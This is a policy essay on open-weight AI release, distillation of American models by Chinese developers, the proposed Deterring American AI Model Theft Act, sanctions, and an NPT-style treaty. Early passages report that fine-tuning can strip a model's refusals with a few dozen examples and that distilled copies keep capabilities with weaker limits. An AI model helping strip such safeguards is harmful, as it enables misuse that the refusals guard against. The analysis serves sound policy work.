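A developer that publishes weights can't take them back. If someone discovers a year later that the model can help make a biological weapon, the developer can correct the next version but not the copies people already have. Users can also remove the model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which defends open models, reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that this takes only a few dozen training examples and a few minutes.

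Gomes argues that restricting open weights may make the world less safe, because people who lose access will use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or switch to providers outside Western regulation, and the authorities will see less of what they are doing. Poorer countries would suffer most. By one count he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. For everyone else, downloading a model somebody else has trained is often the only practical way to have one under their own control.

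His evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but mostly restrictions of other kinds. He cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Neither shows what happens when developers stop publishing weights. Employees can ignore a ban on public tools because the tools are still easy to reach, whereas unreleased weights are not available to download.

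The displacement argument therefore depends on whether somebody else will publish an equally good model. In 2026 this was a serious problem for any unilateral American ban. Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a large service that directs requests to different models, according to the National Law Review. Singapore's national model, SEA-LION, had moved to a Chinese base model. An American ban would have pushed more users toward Chinese models. The argument would be weaker if Chinese developers also held back their best weights, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship in November. However, China promises easier licensing for open-source releases.

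Gomes also points out that customers can remove the refusals from closed models if the provider lets them train the models further. In the study he cites, researchers did so with ten examples for less than $0.20. Closed models therefore aren't automatically safe, but their providers can inspect the training data, stop offering the service or close an account, and they would lose all three options by publishing the weights.

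He proposes instead to build checks into the chips that run AI. The chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, report regularly to an authority, and tie the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them freely. He accepts that older chips would lack these features for years. The restriction on copying would make his proposal closer to licensing than to publication for frontier models. That conflicts with the openness he wants to preserve, since a model is open mostly because people are free to copy it.

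The best argument for restricting release accepts that some users will move elsewhere. Most of them are harmless, and a government can tolerate being unable to monitor them. It worries more about the few who want to cause mass casualties but lack the skill or money. Mark and Scher argue in legal terms that an open model with dangerous capabilities would erode the limits on those people's resources. If a release would be the first to give them a particular ability, even a year's delay is valuable, and a developer that publishes decides for everyone to forgo it.

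Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need them too. Shivam reports that Nvidia and partners including Microsoft and IBM founded an Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, arguing that security teams need models they can inspect and run themselves. An industry letter of August 2026, posted by Microsoft (2026) and by NVIDIA as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, says that open weights let organisations choose a cheaper model for each job and keep frontier models for the hardest problems. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models. The letter's argument is convincing for most models, but it doesn't show that the most dangerous model in a given year should have open weights.

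### Options short of a ban

Governments could require tests before release. Gomes supports such testing as an industry norm, along with having expert teams try to make the model misbehave. Testers of an open model have to assume that users will remove its refusals, so they should remove them too and train the model further in the dangerous subject before testing it. Testing costs little compared with training a frontier model, but it only helps if someone can postpone the release when the results are bad.

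A simpler option is a fixed delay. A developer could sell access to a model for six months before publishing the weights, which would give the developer time to find problems while it could still correct them. The delay would help defend against cyber-attacks, because software companies could use it to repair flaws that the model finds. It would help much less against biological weapons, because instructions that work today will probably still work in six months.

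Staged access gives vetted users access to a model before everyone else. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, whose members used a hosted model. Sending weights to vetted researchers is riskier because the weights can leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did. Weights restricted to approved people also don't count as "published", so the developer loses the exclusion for published material and might need export licences for foreign recipients.

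A limit that applied only above a danger threshold would not affect most open models. It would also be the easiest to defend in court, because the government could tie the restriction to a specific harm. Mark and Scher suggest using the risk categories in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety frameworks as a starting point. The threshold would have to be based on what a model adds to what people can already do with published models and ordinary search engines. Otherwise it would restrict new models for abilities that are already available to anyone.

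These options work best together. A law could require tests for models near the frontier, allow publication by default if officials don't object within, say, 30 days, and let them block a release only when the tests show a defined and serious danger. The developer could challenge the decision in court. Vetted defenders could use a blocked model through a hosted service, and officials would review the restriction at fixed intervals. Such a law wouldn't stop a developer in another country from releasing an equally dangerous model, but it would interfere with far less speech and research than a ban on open weights.

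## Barring recipients from acquiring models, by theft or by copying outputs

The licensing and publication rules described so far apply when a developer decides to share something. They do not stop someone from stealing a model, or a company from opening accounts under false names, paying for a model's answers and training its own model on them. A developer can therefore obey every rule and still lose the capability that the rules protect.

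A duty on the acquirer makes taking a model wrongful, however well the possessor guarded it. The duty can also cover someone who buys stolen weights from the thief. A government can enforce it against a foreign company by withholding, for example, chips, bank payments or market access. Violations are hard to prove, however. If the acquirer is in another country, most of the evidence is in the logs of the victim, which is often the acquirer's competitor.

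Copying a model's outputs is a harder case in law than stealing its weights, because the developer was selling the outputs, while a weight thief breaks into a system and takes a secret file. Most of the accusations and bills of 2026 concern outputs.

### What a copier gets and what it still needs

In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute that wants strong countermeasures, describes four ways to use a stronger model's answers to train a weaker one. A developer can ask the stronger model for new training examples, imitate its worked reasoning, have it remove errors from training data, or have it grade the weaker model's attempts. Grading becomes more valuable as tasks get harder, because a simple program can check a sum but only a very capable model can judge whether a large program still works after being converted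 into another language.

A model copied from another model's outputs may stay weak at tasks that the copier's questions didn't cover, and the copier doesn't learn the design of the original network. Many American developers also hide their models' full reasoning from customers, although users sometimes trick a model into revealing it.

A distilled model may not refuse the requests that the original would. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research suggesting that such a model can have substantial abilities but weaker limits on their use. This matters most for preventing misuse, especially if the copier publishes the weights.

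The copier also needs a strong model of its own to start from. In the earlier example, training a model with 95 billion active parameters took about 2.3 x 10^25 operations. Training it further on 400 billion tokens of copied answers would take 6 x 95 billion x 400 billion, or about 2.3 x 10^23 operations, a hundredth as much. Distillation therefore takes little extra computation for a company that has completed the main training run, but it is much less useful without that run.

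Skilled staff still have to choose the questions, discard bad answers and decide how to mix the rest with other data. In reinforcement learning, the weaker model must produce its own attempts on its owner's chips, even if a stronger model grades them. But copying answers does save the copier computing power, because the original developer's chips generate them.

### The accusations of February and July 2026

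In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many accounts could have looked like busy ordinary customers. According to Just Security, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests.

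Anthropic said the campaigns targeted different capabilities. DeepSeek focused on reasoning and used Claude to grade answers, while Moonshot focused on using tools and carrying out tasks. MiniMax, which accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, focused on tool use and programming. CNAS recounts that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

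The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically and had used third-party routers to get around the company's access limits. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but didn't name who was responsible.

*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported on July 22 that a senior official had made a more specific accusation, that Moonshot covertly distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown, the public had been able to use Fable for less than four weeks in total. That is long enough to improve particular skills late in training, but hardly long enough to build the foundations of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, unless Moonshot had earlier access.

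DeepSeek had already denied an earlier version of the charge, that its R1 model had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The denial appeared in the exchange with reviewers that accompanied its paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. The company accepted there that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. The reply doesn't cover the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described five months later.

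Outsiders have checked only some of these claims. CNAS scanned the internet for software used to resell access to American models and found a disproportionate number of installations in Hong Kong and Singapore. It also found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 sales. A large grey market clearly exists, but it also serves people who only want help with translation or code. Outsiders would need the American companies' logs to connect particular accounts to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

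Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* acknowledges that the debate has relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. It argues that an official assessment would make it harder for Beijing, the Chinese developers or anyone else to casually dismiss the accusations. Reports of similar behaviour from three American companies are better evidence than a report from one, but all three compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit if customers distrusted cheaper Chinese models.

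### How much the copying contributes

Even if every accusation is true, the copied answers may explain little of the Chinese models' ability. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS concludes, however, that even divided among the three companies, this volume would be larger by "orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used in the stage of R1's training that imitated good answers.

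That overstates the difference, which is closer to one order of magnitude than to several. A third of the total is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or eight to 21 times DeepSeek's amount. The companies also didn't take equal shares. If tokens were proportional to exchanges, DeepSeek and Moonshot together collected roughly 28 billion to 75 billion. These are still large amounts for the later stages of training, where a few good examples can help more than a lot of ordinary text. But all 400 billion tokens would be only 1% of a main training run of 40 trillion tokens.

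CNAS also argues that well-run companies wouldn't keep copying outputs if they didn't benefit from it. That is reasonable, but copying costs so little that even a modest benefit could justify it. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 several years ago. The companies' persistence suggests that the outputs are worth more than a few million dollars to them, but doesn't show that the companies depend on them.

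Other evidence comes from people in the Chinese industry. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread. These remarks show that some insiders think distillation matters, but they don't measure how much it matters.

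Few controlled tests have measured how much copied outputs improve a model. According to CNAS, Epoch AI ran limited tests on publicly available distilled models and found meaningful gains on specific benchmarks. To measure the effect on a leading Chinese model, someone would have to train it with and without the copied answers, keeping everything else the same. Outsiders don't have the starting model, its private training data or the copied answers, and each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

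Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and mathematics than on abstract puzzles, which would be expected if their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to copy. But CNAS accepts that the same pattern would appear if the developers had put their limited resources into commercially useful skills.

Just Security supports sanctions but concedes that the gain from any particular distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside. Mertens and colleagues find that computing power explains most of the best models' performance, which is another reason for caution about how much distillation helps. Distillation most likely gives companies that could already build good models a useful boost in chosen skills. That would justify trying to stop it, particularly for dangerous skills, but it doesn't support the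 claim that Chinese developers would fall far behind without it.

### Sharing warnings among developers

A copier can spread its requests across several providers, so that each sees too few to recognise the copying. A developer can examine traffic that comes directly to it, but may see little of the traffic from customers who use the same model through a cloud company. Amazon, for example, promises customers of its cloud service that it won't share their inputs and outputs with model developers. Services that route requests to many models can also hide the user's identity from the developer.

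By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect these campaigns, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. They shared some of it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that the companies shared little because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed competitors to exchange.

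Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, and Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law the next year. An article in Just Security calls for a similar statement from the agencies on distillation, followed by a statute from Congress. CNAS also wants the agencies to clarify the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about customers but allows disclosures that protect the provider's own rights and property.

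CNAS proposes that providers share signs of a campaign without sharing the text of the conversations. A provider could convert a suspicious prompt into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical prompts but doesn't reveal their wording. If several providers recorded the same hashes, they might be seeing parts of one campaign. CNAS would exclude personal information about legitimate users. It also recommends that the Frontier Model Forum admit xAI and the American routing services, and that the National Security Agency tell companies which organisations are behind suspicious accounts.

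Sharing warnings among providers would probably do more against distillation than any single company's filters, and it could start without new sanctions. But if one provider wrongly flagged a start-up, several others might close its accounts the same week. The companies would need to investigate each warning before acting on it and offer a way to appeal.

### Legal tools, from closed accounts to blocked property

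| Tool | What the accuser must show | Reach over a company in China |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | A breach of contract | The provider can close accounts but may never collect damages |
| Computer-fraud law | Access without permission; beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case | Weak unless the people responsible travel or have assets abroad |
| Trade-secret law | A protected secret and improper means of getting it | Weak for the same reason |
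| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Knowing involvement in a significant theft of trade secrets that threatens the United States | Strong over property and business within American jurisdiction |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Strong for chips and other controlled items, doubtful for hosted models |
| Emergency financial sanctions | That the company meets the criteria in a presidential order | Very strong, because foreign banks also tend to comply |

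A provider can enforce its own terms within minutes, but Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Suing is slower. In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had resold stolen access to its AI service for making sexual deepfakes. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which suggests how hard it would be to collect damages from a network of account sellers.

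The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies fairly well to the use of false identities and stolen accounts, but much less well to a customer who uses an honestly obtained account for a forbidden purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their authorised access merely because they have an improper motive for getting information otherwise available to them.

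Trade-secret law fits the theft of weights, which are valuable, secret and closely guarded. It is less clear whether a model's answers are secret once the developer has sold them to a customer. American law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a trade secret and reverse engineering as a proper one. A developer would therefore stress that the copier used false accounts, while the copier would say that it had only studied a product on sale. Even with a good case, prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants from China to trial.

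The government can use the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act without a trial. The State Department used it in October 2026 against Linwei Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, but that case involved stolen files. If the government used the act against a distiller, it would face the same question of whether outputs are trade secrets. Just Security advises against relying on the act at first.

BIS can add a company to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. Just Security argues that the February disclosures meet this standard for all three accused developers, and points out that BIS listed another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, in January 2025. Listing the three would make it harder for them to buy American chips, but it might also lead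 them to open new subsidiaries, as other companies have done within weeks of being listed.

But listing a company might not stop it from asking an American model questions, because BIS has usually treated remote use as outside its rules. CNAS wants Congress to change that by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

Financial sanctions would not depend on how BIS defines an export. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare an emergency and forbid Americans to provide AI services to named foreign companies. The harshest sanctions block all of a company's property within American jurisdiction and forbid nearly all dealings with it. They also cover any company at least half owned by blocked parties.

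Just Security would start by putting the three developers on the Entity List and reserve full blocking sanctions for those that continued. CNAS would impose full sanctions first on the intermediaries that sell access, while barring Americans from providing AI services to the developers. Both want to leave room for bargaining. That seems wise, because Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the sanctions could affect American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Sanctions also could not remove a skill from a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, or from the other Chinese models that had learned from it.

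### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, clause by clause

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April 2026. The bill would leave most penalties to officials' discretion but require them to investigate and to publish names.

Section 2 contains non-binding opinions of Congress. It describes extraction from closed American models as a threat to national security, and it describes training that follows an owner's terms as legitimate research.

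Section 3 defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train other models. Officials may infer the purpose from the number, pattern and timing of the queries, among other things.

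All three conditions in the definition concern querying, so it does not fit a break-in to steal weights well, even though section 2 mentions weights. A Senate text on GovInfo avoids this problem because its definition of unauthorised access to AI includes both copying weights and systematic querying.

An "entity of concern" includes any foreign person or company that is based in China or Russia, acts under the direction of one based there, or carries out an extraction attack. A French company that carried out such an attack could therefore qualify, but an American company could not.

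Section 4 would give the State Department 180 days to determine which entities of concern have carried out attacks and which have sold fraudulent accounts. The department would also have to check whether foreign governments helped them, estimate the damage and plan how to work with allies. The Commerce Department would report to Congress within 210 days and update the report annually for three years. It would also keep looking for new attacks, set up a confidential channel for companies to report them, and publish advice on defending against them.

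The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who had carried out or directed attacks in the past year. Entries could stay online for up to five years. Officials could not publish a company's confidential information without its permission.

Section 5(a) requires the committee that decides on Entity List additions to vote on identified attackers, sellers of fraudulent accounts, and affiliates at least 50% owned by them. The clause covers those whom officials identify through the routine checks that follow the initial assessment, but the vote is due within 210 days, only 30 days after the deadline for that assessment. Read literally, the clause wouldn't require a vote on a company that officials named in the initial assessment but that then stopped the activity. Just Security interprets the clause more broadly, as covering everyone identified under section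 4.

Under Section 5(b), the president "may" use IEEPA to block the property of identified entities of concern. Exceptions include food, medicine, humanitarian aid and intelligence work. Violators would face IEEPA's usual penalties. An independent account reseller in Singapore might fall outside this clause, because it counts as an entity of concern only if it takes part in an attack or works under Chinese or Russian direction. It could still face a vote on adding it to the Entity List.

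The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283* lists 21 cosponsors, 19 of them Republicans. In May, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the committee's version would cost $35 million from 2026 to 2031, including the cost of the equivalent of five full-time employees. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) projects that penalties would affect very few additional people and companies.

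Huizenga then tried to attach the text to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) puts the Commerce Department, rather than the State Department, in charge of the assessment and the public list. Submitting an amendment to the Rules Committee doesn't guarantee a vote. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while senators were stalled on their own version.

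The defence bill was still unfinished in the autumn. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the House with the one from the Senate's armed services committee. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass the model theft act, which had still not become law.

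### The White House memorandum and the voluntary-standards bill

The executive branch had set out its own policy on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios of the White House's science and technology office signed National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). The memorandum accused groups based mainly in China of deliberate, "industrial-scale" distillation. It promised to tell American companies about the groups' tactics, help the companies coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

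The memorandum imposed no penalty, although the Associated Press's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) describes the policy as a promised crackdown. In the most immediate action, on 24 April, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about the three Chinese developers and sent Beijing a formal message.

Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have 180 days to begin consulting companies and a year to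 publish the standards after writing them, but no deadline for writing them. The bill went to the House science committee.

*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports one sponsor's argument that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Voluntary standards would do little to reduce the incentive to copy. But they could help smaller developers that lack a security team, and a definition from NIST could make later penalties more precise.

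### Objections to the act, and possible repairs

Critics worry most about the role of private contracts. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a report from Taipei, explains that terms of service are an unclear basis for federal sanctions because they differ between companies and can change often. If a company added a ban on training with its outputs, something a foreign customer had been allowed to do the day before could become an "attack".

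A German doctoral student might ask a closed model 2,000 questions under her own name and use the answers to improve a small open model. If the closed model's terms prohibit this, she is carrying out a model extraction attack as the bill defines it, and because she is a foreign person, that makes her an entity of concern. Officials would probably ignore her, but the bill has no minimum scale, so they could put her on the same public list as a company with 20,000 false accounts.

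The remedy 何 describes would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. This would exclude the student but still cover the conduct that Anthropic alleged. Congress could not achieve this just by deleting the condition about terms of service, because another condition covers anyone who gets around "contractual" access controls. Congress could also borrow the phrase "at scale", which CNAS included in its definition to leave out minor violations. A company that bought huge numbers of answers under its real name might fall outside the narrower definition, but its supplier could identify it and cut off its access.

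The bill also sets no standard of proof for the public list. Officials would have to rely heavily on the American companies that reported the attacks, because five additional employees could not independently examine many millions of log entries. A Chinese developer might never see the evidence against it, since officials cannot publish a company's confidential information without permission. 何 reports a proposal to require a public summary of the evidence for every accusation. Having government specialists check a sample of the original logs would also help, particularly if the accuser and the accused sell competing products.

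Ordinary research would also depend on the owner's permission. Distillation is a standard technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI has sold tools for it, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for its open Olmo 3 model. The bill protects training that an owner authorises, but a safety researcher may need to train a copy to study a fault the owner would rather not disclose. The critics cited by 何 want explicit protection for safety research and open-source development.

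Another objection, which Just Security acknowledges, is that American developers are being hypocritical, because they trained their own models on data scraped from the internet. The developers could answer that using false identities and stolen credentials is different from reading a public web page. But this answer justifies a rule against deception, which is closer to the proposed fix than to the bill's current text.

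Cloud companies and routing services would have to screen customers for links to listed developers and their affiliates. Just Security considers their concerns legitimate and recommends giving them time to wind down existing contracts, along with general licences for harmless dealings. It also argues that sanctions are meant to change behaviour, so a listed company needs to know how to get off the list. The clause that creates the public list contains no procedure for appeal or early removal. Congress could add one, and let a company earn removal by closing its fraudulent accounts and accepting checks that it had stopped the conduct that got it listed.

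## Pairing the duties in an international agreement

Export controls restrict people who hold a model, while the American distillation bill would penalise people who copy one. Both are national measures that other governments have no duty to help enforce. In an international agreement, possessors would promise not to pass on controlled models in return for acquirers' promise not to take them. The main precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968.

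### The nuclear treaty, article by article

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, and seven of the treaty's eleven articles matter most here.

Article I binds the possessors, which the treaty calls nuclear-weapon states. They may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". They also may not help, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Article II places matching duties on non-nuclear-weapon states. They may not receive the weapons or control over them, make or otherwise acquire them, or seek or accept help in making them.

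Article III adds safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Non-nuclear-weapon states must accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work, but the treaty doesn't require nuclear-weapon states to do so. Every party also promises not to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment designed to process it, unless the material will be under safeguards. No member can therefore lawfully supply these items to a non-nuclear-weapon state that refuses inspection.

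Articles IV and VI contain most of what the non-nuclear states get in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group, says in its commentary *Understanding the text of the treaty* that the duty to disarm is vague and has no clear timeline.

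Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. A state that tests a bomb later doesn't gain that status, so hurrying to test one brings no legal reward. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

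### What each duty lacks on its own

If only the possessors had promised not to transfer nuclear weapons, a buyer they turned away could accept them from a smuggler, a thief or a supplier outside the treaty without breaking any promise. If only the non-nuclear states had promised not to acquire them, each would have to worry that a possessor might arm its neighbour. With both duties in place, a willing transfer requires two governments to break their promises, and evidence from either side can expose both.

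If a state without nuclear weapons stole one, it would breach Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the state it stole from would not breach Article I. Article I doesn't specify how well possessors must guard their weapons, perhaps because governments already had strong reasons to guard them. Developers have weaker reasons to guard model weights, so an AI agreement would need an explicit duty to secure them.

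Article I also allows one possessor to help another improve its bomb designs, although not to hand over a finished bomb. Its ban on transfer covers any recipient, but its ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. Model weights correspond roughly to the finished bomb, and training methods to the help. Applied to AI, the same wording would bar an American developer from sending weights to a Chinese one, but would let it teach the Chinese developer how to train a better model. The United States and China worry about each other more than about anyone else, so an AI treaty would have to ban assistance between possessors too.

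### The treaty's record

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states might rise sharply within a decade. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, count only nine today, although about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea acquired them after withdrawing from it (*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, concedes these failures in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* but calls the regime "one of the last points of stability that we have".

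It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the treaty caused. Many states that gave up the bomb had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and fissile material is difficult to make. The peaceful exchange in Article IV may even have worked against the rest of the treaty. Stafford and Trager cite research showing that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of those studies also found that states that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, some critics think the sharing policy has done more harm than good.

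But the treaty might have had far fewer members without that exchange. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the ban on transfers. Other governments, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to peaceful technology before the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. The scholar Swango disputes that the treaty was a technology bargain, because the United States had not committed to helping the states that gave up weapons. But he also reports that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they couldn't join unless they got something in exchange.

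### Translating the articles for weights and methods

| Article | A version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| I: no transfer | Possessors don't pass on controlled weights or methods, or help others build controlled models | Companies hold most of the weights |
| II: no receipt or manufacture | Others don't steal, buy, accept or copy them, and perhaps don't train equivalents | A ban on training would block a civilian industry |
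| III: safeguards | Inspectors check large data centres, and suppliers sell chips only to states that accept the checks | Inspectors can weigh uranium but can't count copies of a file |
| IV: peaceful use | Members get AI services and help in using them | The same model can help a hospital and a hacker |
| VI: disarmament | Possessors negotiate limits on their own models | A promise without a date may lead nowhere |
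| IX: cut-off date | A date or a test settles who is a possessor | New developers keep reaching the frontier |
| X: withdrawal | A state may leave after giving notice | It keeps every copy and method it has received |

The ease of copying weights weakens the whole design. If a nuclear plant reports 100 kilograms of enriched uranium and inspectors find 95, they know that some is missing. A data centre still has all its weights after a thief copies them, so the same check would not reveal the theft. An AI agreement would therefore depend far more on preventing the first leak than on tracking the weights afterwards.

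The ban on manufacture in Article II is harder to apply to AI. A state can run nuclear power stations without building bombs, and inspectors can tell the difference reasonably well. But a single training run may produce a model that is good at both medicine and cyber-attacks. If an AI treaty banned manufacture, states such as France and the United Arab Emirates would have to give up hope of training a frontier model. Without a ban, any state with enough chips could lawfully build the kind of model it had promised not to steal.

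*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes non-proliferation combined with norms of use as the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies. It also warns that this approach may work less well for AI, because only specialists handle the inputs to nuclear technology, while billions of people will use AI and can carry it on ordinary devices.

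The cut-off date is another problem. If negotiators fixed a list of possessors in 2026, it would soon leave out new developers. If they revised the list every year, a government could gain a possessor's privileges by training a large model before the next review, the incentive that the 1967 date removed. It would be better to revise a list of controlled models each year and give every state both duties. A state whose companies held a listed model could not pass it on, and no state could take a listed model from another.

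### Binding companies through their governments

A treaty binds states, but the weights of frontier models are mostly on companies' servers. Governments faced a similar problem in trying to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and smugglers. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) required every state to pass and enforce laws against non-state actors making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and guard sensitive items, police their borders, and control exports, re-exports and the financing of the trade. The Council called on each state to report its progress within six months, and invited those with the means to help states that lacked the necessary laws or staff.

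An AI version of the resolution would require each government to know which companies hold controlled weights, set a security standard for them, and punish anyone who passes the weights on. The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", and a developer with a government licence could argue that it falls outside this definition. The AI version should change the definition so that the new duties apply to all companies, licensed or not.

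The existing resolution might already cover a few models. It requires states to control "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that people could use to design or produce these weapons. If a government listed a model that could help design a biological weapon, it could argue that other states must control its weights too. Those states could reply that one country's list doesn't create duties for another.

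The Security Council can act much faster than a treaty conference. President George W. Bush announced in 2003 that the United States would seek what became Resolution 1540, and the Council passed it on 28 April 2004. But the five permanent members debated the draft among themselves for months before opening it to others, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, found a high level of cooperation in the early period, but also suspicion about enforcement, even among those who agreed with the aims. A state that objects has few options. Chatham House's legal briefing on the resolution concludes that everyone must treat the Council's decisions as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up a case and rules otherwise.

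An AI resolution would need at least nine votes from the Security Council's 15 members and would fail if any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, vetoed it. A few governments could therefore impose duties on countries that had little say in writing them.

### A short set of clauses and three tests

The clauses below are an illustration, and no government has proposed them.

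1. An expert body lists controlled models and methods by capability, and revises the list every year.
2. No party transfers a listed item, or control over it, to anyone in another country, or helps anyone there build one, without the body's approval. Publication counts as a transfer.
3. No party steals, buys or accepts a listed item without that approval, or trains a model on large volumes of a listed model's outputs without the provider's permission.
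4. Each party applies clauses 2 and 3 to the companies and people under its authority, requires holders to meet a security standard, and punishes breaches.
5. Parties get access to listed models over the internet on published terms. A provider may refuse a customer for stated security reasons, but no government may cut off a whole country without notice and an independent review.
6. A party may build its own listed model if it tells the others and accepts inspection.
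7. A party may leave on six months' notice, but clauses 2 and 4 still apply to everything it received as a member.

If Japan asked an American developer for the weights of a listed model, the developer would need the expert body's approval under clause 2, even though Japan is a close ally. BIS's 2025 rule would have let a Japanese company have the weights if it stored them securely. An exception for allies would make the treaty easier for the United States to accept, but China would want one for its own partners, and the two exceptions together might cover most of the world. The developer could instead keep control of the weights and run the model on its own servers in Japan. That would give Japan fast service and some legal power over the site, but Japan would still depend on the developer and the American government to keep the model running.

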